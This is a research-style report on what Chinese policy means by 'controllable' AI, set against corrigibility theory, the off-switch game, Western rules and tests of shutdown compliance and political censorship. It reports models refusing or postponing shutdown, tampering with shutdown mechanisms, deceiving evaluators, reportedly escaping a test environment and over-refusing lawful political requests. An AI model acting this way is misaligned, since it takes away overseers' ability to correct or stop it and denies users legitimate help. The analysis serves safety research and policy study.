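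The alarm is also a weak point. Prediction error measures how unfamiliar a text is, so a harmless poem in a rare dialect might set it off while a harmful request in ordinary language might not. A system that wanted to avoid the committee could choose not to report a conflict. Yang and colleagues aim to catch more than 90 percent of conflicts, but they report no trial. Their argument about strength also counts against their solution, because if people cannot force a superintelligence to obey, they cannot force it to keep a contract.

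The dispute is therefore mainly about the future balance of power between people and AI. Yao and colleagues assume that people can keep final authority if they act in time. Yang and Zeng doubt that this authority would last over AI far more capable than people. They disagree much less about the systems that companies sell today, since Zeng trusts testing and repair, and Yang's team accepts ordinary risk management.

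### How close the institutes are to the state

| Body or authors | Where control mainly lies | Main word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua CISS (Li) | In the system's behaviour and in people's ability to intervene | Control | University centre; not official |
| The academy | In operators' tools and company procedures | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | State institute that drafts industry pledges and standards |
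| Shanghai AI Laboratory | In measured limits on the model | Trustworthy | State-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | In limits on AI's behaviour | Red lines | Individual scientists, Chinese and foreign |
| Yao and colleagues | In people's final authority, if they can prove it works | Control | University; written for the World AI Conference |
| Yang and colleagues | In a contract, with a human committee | Contract | University; written for the same conference |
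| Zeng | In the end, in the system's own morality | Morality and alignment | State academy; speaking for himself |
| Liu and Xu | In technology, people and rules together | Controllable | University scholars |

Both Fudan teams published in July 2026 for the conference that Xi opened. One of them rejected the question of who controls whom, which suggests that Xi's formula does not dictate what scholars write about superintelligence. It also means that no single institute's paper can be taken as the official view.

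The academy's usage is the best guide to how officials use the word, because its staff work on documents that companies have to follow or feel they should. It is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks, and it has added a category for frontier risks to the safety benchmark it runs with more than 30 organisations. If "controllable" gains a testable meaning, it is more likely to come from work like this than from a glossary. For now the academy applies the word to a bank's servers, a medical answer and a model that will not shut down, without specifying which sense it means.

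## Is "controllable" the same as corrigible?

A model that will not shut down, like the one the academy describes, is not corrigible. Officials who ask for controllable AI may want a system that accepts correction, or they may mean any system that people can correct, even if it resists.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They set at least four conditions:

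1. The system tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems, so it builds only systems that are corrigible too.

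### Why a goal-directed system resists correction

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the goal of delivering parcels as cheaply as possible, and the agent saves money by cutting the drivers' rest breaks. The programmers notice and want to change its goal. Deliveries would cost more after the change, so any action that prevents it, such as hiding the drivers' hours, scores better under the agent's current goal than accepting it.

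Soares and colleagues argue that almost any agent that maximises a score has an incentive to keep its goal, and so to resist or deceive people who want to change it. The agent doesn't need to fear death or bear ill will to have this incentive, which remains even if the agent understands what the programmers meant.

Penalties for deception do not remove the incentive, because the agent still gains if it can change the programmers' beliefs in a way that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They consider it unwise to build a system that has reason to resist its makers but lacks the means.

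Rewarding the system for shutting down creates a different problem. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing its job, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press its shutdown button first. The agent can reassure its programmers, which lowers that chance to 10 percent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either action reduces the reward for finishing the job by 5 points. The agent's best choice depends on how many points it gets for shutting down when told to.

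| Reward for shutting down | Expected score if it does neither | If it reassures them | If it alarms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

An agent that gets too little reward for shutting down will talk its programmers out of pressing the shutdown button, and one that gets too much will misbehave so that they press it. Setting the reward equal to the value of doing the job removes both incentives. But an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair a broken one, so it still doesn't meet all four conditions for corrigibility.

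### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a positive reason for a robot to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot is considering an action that affects a person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's aim is to do what is good for her, but only she knows how good the action is.

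Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she always judges correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0, because she stops it | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Waiting is worth 8 more than acting and 6 more than switching off. The incentive to leave the switch alone is the smaller of these, 6, since the robot would otherwise take the better of the two alternatives. In general the incentive is

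Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action, E is the expected value, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value.

If the robot is instead certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by waiting, because it no longer learns anything from the person's decision. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting and waiting both bring 10. If it knows the action is worth −20, switching off and waiting both bring 0.

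The robot's incentive to wait for the person turns negative if she also makes mistakes. If she judges correctly nine times in ten, a robot that is sure its action is worth +10 expects 9 from waiting and 10 from acting, so it bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A big red off switch would not help there, and the car should not offer one.

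Some uncertainty restores the incentive to wait even when people err. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculated the value of waiting for a fallible person as the benefit of the good actions she allows minus the harm from the bad ones she allows. With the original odds and a person who is right nine times in ten, that is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20, or 4.6, so waiting is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once she is right less than about 57 percent of the time.

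The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's judgement. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for the same person is worth 8.45, so it overrides her even though she is nearly always right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows more generally that, when people are fallible, a system will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain.

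### Control from outside and a disposition within

Engineers could also change the game so that the robot cannot act without asking. Even a robot certain that its action is worth +10 would then have to propose it and wait, so its operators would have it under control. But if the person it waits for errs in one decision out of ten, the robot loses a point on average compared with acting. It would regain that point by getting around the restriction, and a capable system may find a way to do so.

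With the original odds, the uncertain robot behaves exactly like the first, so its operators couldn't tell the two apart by watching. But if the barrier failed, the uncertain robot would still wait, because bypassing the person is worth −2 and asking her is worth 4.6. Both robots are controllable while the barrier lasts, but the uncertain one also has a reason to accept control, which is what corrigibility adds.

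The main tools in Chinese agent policy are sandboxes, minimal permissions and human approval. These restrict the actions a system can take without changing how much it values the actions they rule out. Of the measures TC260 describes, only training could change that.

Officials can fairly defend relying on barriers, because nobody has shown how to build corrigibility into a large model reliably. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a system that already tries to serve the person, and building one is itself an unsolved problem. Soares and colleagues had raised a related difficulty with the example of a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would learn the answer from them, but it would still resist being turned off to stop it drugging them, because it is unsure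 only about which drug to use.

The incentive to wait may also weaken with repeated approvals. An agent that has seen a manager approve the same kind of payment a thousand times learns little by asking again.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), proves that no single reward score can secure corrigibility in every setting where a system may tamper with its reward and some disasters earn reward. He proposes five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, pursuing the task. This ranking is more exact than anything in the Chinese documents, which do not say what a model should do when a task and a stop order conflict. But his proof concerns a formal agent whose designers can set these goals, while companies shape language models by training,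 with less predictable results.

The size of the problem is also in doubt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the standard arguments support the fear that people will be catastrophically unable to shut AI down. It finds that clarifying the problem may weaken the traditional case for existential risk, and that some proposed solutions make AI considerably less useful. If that is right, barriers may be enough for longer than Soares and colleagues expected.

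### The Chinese clauses against the four conditions

The table uses the closest official text for each condition. "Partly" means that officials recognise the bad behaviour but do not ask for the matching good behaviour.

| Condition | Nearest official Chinese text | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correction and shutdown | Ethical Norms, 2021: people may halt a system at any time. TC260, 2026: models may refuse to stop | Yes, as a right of people and a risk of models |
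| Does not manipulate or deceive overseers | TC260, 2026: models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities | Partly; the item does not cover talking an operator out of a stop order |
| Repairs safety measures or reports a failure | TC260, 2026: models may get round safeguards or disable shutdown scripts. Agent policy, 2026: developers should detect, block and recover | Partly; repair is the developers' job |
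| Builds only systems that are corrigible too | TC260's first framework, 2024: future AI may replicate itself | No; copying is a danger, but the item says nothing about whether copies obey |

The fourth gap matters in practice because agents already hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose an agent starts five helpers and its operator then interrupts the agent, as the 2021 norms allow, while the helpers keep working. Some Chinese scientists have gone further than officials. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that calls for the immediate termination of any system that crosses a red line, "including all copies". Even this would only require the people running the shutdown to stop the copies, and would not make the copies cooperate.

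TC260's explanation of why models break rules is closer to the theory of corrigibility than its remedies are. In item 2.1.1(d), TC260 attributes a model's rule-breaking to its effort "to complete a task or goal" (为完成任务或者目标). Item 2.2.3(c) concerns agents that, while pursuing a legitimate task, form the intention to attack a computer network and carry out the attack themselves. In both items, as with the parcel company, the trouble comes from an ordinary goal, without malice, self-awareness or a wish to survive.

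TC260's earlier scenario of AI seeking power, in version 2.0, began with a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to Outlook India. The new explanation applies to models now in use, and suggests that developers could address the danger by changing how they set and train goals.

TC260 has not fully connected the two accounts. It still classes AI's escape from human control as a "derivative" risk in the opening of its chapter on risks, alongside effects on society, culture and the environment, but it classes an AI's refusal to stop as an "inherent" risk. Soares and colleagues would see the refusal as an early form of the escape.

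Item 2.1.1(b), on models that fail to internalise safety rules, is the best evidence that officials want models disposed to follow the rules as well as blocked from breaking them. A model that had internalised a rule to obey stop orders would partly meet the first condition. But TC260 does not say that the rules include accepting correction, and a model could internalise a ban on illegal content without becoming easier to switch off.

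### How Western texts describe human control

Western governments also write mostly about what people can do to a system. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a British summit in November 2023. Its signatories warn of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin). This wording links control to alignment in a single phrase, which Xi did not do in Shanghai, but it sets no condition an engineer could check.

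Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more exact. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them safely with a stop button or similar procedure. The people in charge must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, like the manager who approves a forged invoice because the agent's explanation sounded right. But the European legislators, like the Chinese expert committee in 2021, placed the duty on people and did not require the system itself to cooperate.

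"Meaningful human control", which Liu and Xu took from the debate on autonomous weapons, also emphasizes what people can do. A system that resisted would make such control harder, so the concept needs something like corrigibility to work with very capable AI, but it does not define that property.

Developers' own documents describe the dispositions a model should have. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the model should not undermine appropriate human oversight even when it disagrees. The model may object openly and decline to help, but should not lie to its overseers, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. OpenAI's Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in themselves.

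| Text | Accepts shutdown | Does not manipulate overseers | Looks after safety measures | Passes this on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Issues of control" only | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, as a duty on makers | Partly, through people's awareness of over-reliance | No | No |
| Meaningful human control | Yes, as a power of people | Partly, since people must understand decisions | No | No |
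| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Yes, as a disposition | Yes | Partly: the model should report unsafe behaviour | Partly: it should not shape other models' training without approval |

A company's stated aims don't prove that its models behave accordingly. Still, the comparison shows that the main difference is between governments and developers. A Chinese official who speaks of human control and a European official who cites Article 14 mean roughly the same kind of thing, and neither is describing corrigibility. The closest Chinese equivalent to the developers' documents would be Alibaba's guide to its models' behaviour.

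### Do China and the West mean the same thing?

China Media Project objects to treating the shared word "safety" as a shared aim. Its 2025 article responds to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans. The article cites the standards that put "core socialist values" at the top, along with sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process had helped to write. Under these questions, advocating human rights may count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art as terrorism or extremism. The group accepts that scientists should look for common ground on catastrophic risks.

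MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) supports the opposite case. MIRI, which helped to define corrigibility, collected Chinese statements about AI risk and found a consistent willingness to engage since at least 2017. Its best example of what "controllable" means comes from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", which is human control in the sense of Article 14. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned in 2025 that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough. Yao's worry is about a model's disposition, but he speaks as a scientist, not for the government.

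MIRI gathered statements that show a desire to cooperate, so its list doesn't show how common such statements are. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge the same limitation in their collection, since they looked for statements about extreme risks. Their collection still contains evidence for both sides. Fang Bingxing, a Chinese specialist in network security, warned in 2020 that machines might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In its 2024 test for chatbots, TC260 told providers to suspend a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day.

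Others discuss the two concerns together. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read TC260's second framework as a sign of growing concern over loss of control, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Brian Tse of Concordia AI takes a similar view, saying the difference is in framing rather than the risks themselves. The commentator in OhmyNews thinks that difference is serious enough to affect diplomacy, because the two governments enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat.

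Much of this dispute is about *anquan*. China Media Project argues from content rules, which do not use the word *kekong*. MIRI's quotations are mostly about control and are little evidence of what Chinese officials would call safe. Both groups can be right, since a Chinese negotiator could sincerely want both a stop button for runaway AI and a ban on certain answers about Taiwan.

The common ground is therefore real but narrower than agreement on "AI safety". It covers one kind of accident, in which an AI system keeps acting after people try to stop it. Negotiators could work on tests for this without agreeing on what a chatbot may say.

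This division leaves one argument from China Media Project unanswered. The project notes that some Western safety specialists count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a system could be disastrous because it obeys the Chinese state perfectly.

### Which humans?

The objection also applies to Xi's formula. "Humans" (人类) cannot all exercise control together, so someone has to act for them, and in China that will usually be an official or a company that answers to one. "AI under human control" may then mean AI under state control.

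Theorists of corrigibility face the same question of who holds the power of correction. Soares and colleagues give it to "the programmers". Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, gives it to "authorized parties", which leaves open who authorises them. *Human Control* (2023) gives it to a human overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the two players in their game could stand for the whole human race and all AI systems together. On that reading, their "human" is as vague as Xi's, because humanity has no single set of preferences for a robot to learn, and they leave the case of a second human to later work.

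A corrigible system may also do harm by obeying. Suppose an AI system proposes to publish a flood warning. The warning is worth 10 to the residents and −5 to the official in charge, who would have to explain why the dam was in bad repair. The official presses the off switch, and a system built to serve the official accepts this as evidence that the warning was a bad idea. The same would happen if a company director suppressed a warning about a faulty product. Nayebi proves in general that a system can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on balance, and that a system can do good on balance without being corrigible.

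Western proposals also let the state order AI systems to be shut down. In November 2026 a panel of experts recommended that California's officials be able to order an emergency shutdown of dangerous AI when companies refuse to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* lists a serious risk of "loss of human control" as one of the grounds for an order, wording that a Chinese regulator could also use.

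State power to halt AI therefore cannot distinguish the Chinese idea of control from the Western one, but the safeguards around that power can. Under the Californian proposal, an order would take effect at once, but developers could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The proposal is not yet law, and the legislature may change or reject it. But its safeguards allow for mistakes by the overseer, whereas China's 2021 norms, which include the right to halt AI, contain no procedure for contesting a halt or a refusal to order one.

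## What tests of Chinese models show

A right to halt an AI system is of little use if the system keeps working when someone tries to stop it. Researchers have begun to test whether Chinese models stop when told to, but they know much more about what the models refuse to say.

### Political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

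The gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology cannot explain all of it. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the developer was based. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which fits the regulatory explanation, but its academic origins may also have made it more open. Seven of the nine models date from 2023.

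Chinese models sometimes gave a false answer instead of no answer. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models and compared each model's responses across political settings. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Each model received 72 requests for each setting. The table gives the share that the models explicitly refused in English.

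| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain this difference, because the activity was the same.

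The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests for help organising people, but only 32.6 percent of requests that just expressed an opinion. They even refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government. The models could distinguish organising from expressing an opinion. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled 95 percent of the plain criticism as involving no mobilisation, though the four models had refused 42 percent of such criticism.

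Liu and colleagues' evidence for a general difference between countries is weaker than their evidence from comparing settings within each model. They compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political requests, but a difference at least that large appeared in about a quarter of the possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups.

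### Refusals that do not look like refusals

In Chinese, the models often deflected requests without openly refusing them, by recommending official channels or hedging heavily. Liu and colleagues classed 23 percent of political answers in Chinese as deflections, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of nine open-weight models from five laboratories, similarly concludes that refusal is no longer the main form of political censorship. Developers can instead train a model to steer its answers, and a test that counts refusals will miss this.

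American government testers have also looked for steering. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Both bodies belong to a government that competes with China in AI, but university researchers also found political restrictions.

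American models also have such restrictions. In the comparison of settings, they refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models, nearly all of them American. According to Fortune (2026), these models sometimes acted as if authoritarian countries' speech limits applied to users elsewhere.

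A refusal is not always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, counted some answers as refusals because the model said it did not know the person. Even so, models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

### Training or an outside filter

A refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter the provider has placed around it. Liu and colleagues counted both, including blocks by a provider's content check, and could not separate them. Anzen Research warns that some of the refusal figures in its small independent audit of Kimi K3 have the same limitation.

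Some restrictions are in the service and others are in the model. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's service sometimes closed a conversation and erased it from the user's history. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) therefore study the services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. But the nine open-weight models had political restrictions in their weights, so a user who downloads one also gets the restrictions. Chinese companies have a reason to train restrictions into their models, because the national standard's 90 percent pass mark applies before any filter.

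A filter limits what reaches the user, while training changes what the model tends to write. Refusal rates alone don't show which method a company has used.

### Does the model stop when told to?

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how three Chinese and four American models respond to orders to stop. They took a record of an AI agent working on a programming task, cut it off at a random point, and inserted a message such as "Stop now, please" or a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up. The model could then stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its trusted operator.

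The main test used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions of real developers). It tried six messages at ten positions in each task, for a total of 63,000 trials. In a smaller test, the model had no way to check the sender. In another, someone had planted a false stop order in a file the model was reading, and the right response was to keep working.

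| Model | SWE-bench: did not stop, with / without signature check | Terminal-Bench: did not stop, with / without signature check | SWE-chat: did not stop, with signature check | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
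| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

With the signature check available, the Chinese models failed to stop in about 8 percent of Terminal-Bench trials on average, compared with less than half a percent for the American models. Seven models are too few to show that country of origin explains the difference. Other factors could also matter, since all three Chinese models have open weights and none of the American ones do, and Qwen 3.8 27B is a small model.

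The planted orders make the ranking less clear. Qwen was the worst at obeying real orders and the best at ignoring false ones, while Gemini was easy to stop with either kind of order. A model that stops for anyone is controllable, but an attacker can control it too. Under Xingyu Zhao's distinction between safety and security, obeying a genuine stop order is a matter of safety and ignoring a forged one is a matter of security. A model can do both if it uses the signature check. Qwen seldom ran the check but wrote most of the Terminal-Bench replies that called the order suspicious.

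Some models checked the signature, which showed that the order was genuine, and still kept working. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after a successful check. In one trial, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. This fits TC260's explanation that models break rules while pursuing ordinary goals.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge limits to their test. It covers only programming work, and a model that talked its operator out of giving the order to stop would get a perfect score. The models could not carry out their commands, so a reply that agrees to stop does not prove that a running system would have stopped. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two outside models, acting as judges, found the SWE-chat transcripts harder to recognise as tests than the other two sets, but this does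 not show what the tested models noticed.

American models did much worse under another test design, which let them tamper with the shutdown mechanism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that in this test, by Schlatter and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs, while most results for the other twelve models suggested little resistance. When the user instructed the models to comply, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

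Failures like these do not show that a developer was insincere. Anthropic instructs its models in its constitution not to resist shutdown, yet Fable 5 kept working in 23 percent of Terminal-Bench trials when it could not check who had sent the shutdown order. Ignoring an unverified message may have been sensible. Alibaba may also sincerely want Qwen to be "trustworthy and controllable" but have trained it badly, or trained it to distrust unexpected instructions.

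### Tests by Chinese institutes

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against its yellow and red lines. In the first round, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line. The laboratory's researchers split the risk that a model copies itself into three parts: the environment the model runs in, the cause of the loss of control, and the abilities the model would need. They describe the cause as a mismatch between the intended objectives and what the system does, which is close to the first half of Li Qiang's definition of loss of control. The second round, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds scenarios in which a model might escape and also covers strategic deception.

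The laboratory's copying tests bear more on how much damage a loss of control could do than on how readily a model accepts correction. A model may obey or ignore orders however capable it is, so its ability to copy itself is weak evidence of whether it would stop when told to.

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of models from Chinese and foreign developers. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends are industry-wide, so they do not show whether Chinese models accept correction less readily than American ones.

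*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments, measures the model's ability to attack computer systems, not its willingness to be corrected. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports a separate claim by the American security firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment. If the claim is right, the incident was a failure of containment, and American companies have had similar ones.

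### Control after the weights are public

Most of the Chinese models in these tests have open weights, so the results apply only to the version the researchers ran. Other people can retrain a copy to answer more freely, and could also make it easier or harder to stop.

Content restrictions have already changed in a model derived from a Chinese one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that researchers asked one of DeepSeek's open models about Uyghur detention camps, and it answered that there was no evidence they existed. A second model, derived from the first, answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The Chinese regulator could order DeepSeek to correct its own service, but the Interim Measures don't apply to a foreign company that runs a derived model abroad.

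In the operational sense, whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model controls it, rather than its developer. A bank with a copy on its own servers can monitor it, switch it off and restore an earlier version without asking the developer.

The freedom to alter a model has practical uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Concordia AI wrote in October 2026 that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open weights.

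### Which senses the tests reach

Tests of Chinese models have produced by far the most evidence on the content sense of *kekong* ("controllable"). Several teams, using different questions and models, found that Chinese models restrict political answers, and Liu and colleagues showed that the restriction depends on whether the subject is China. These results are evidence that companies control what their models say, but not that officials mean this kind of control when they write *kekong*.

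Researchers have tested the operational sense of "controllable" by measuring whether a model agrees to stop during programming work, but not whether an operator could notice a problem in time or restore the system afterwards. These tests cover part of the first condition of corrigibility, accepting shutdown, and none of the other three.

None of these tests measures the human-control sense, because each shutdown trial covers only one agent's response to one order. Tests of copying and deception measure abilities that would make human control harder to keep. The tests also provide no evidence about the procurement sense, because no one can tell from a model's answers who made its chips or whether the supply could stop.
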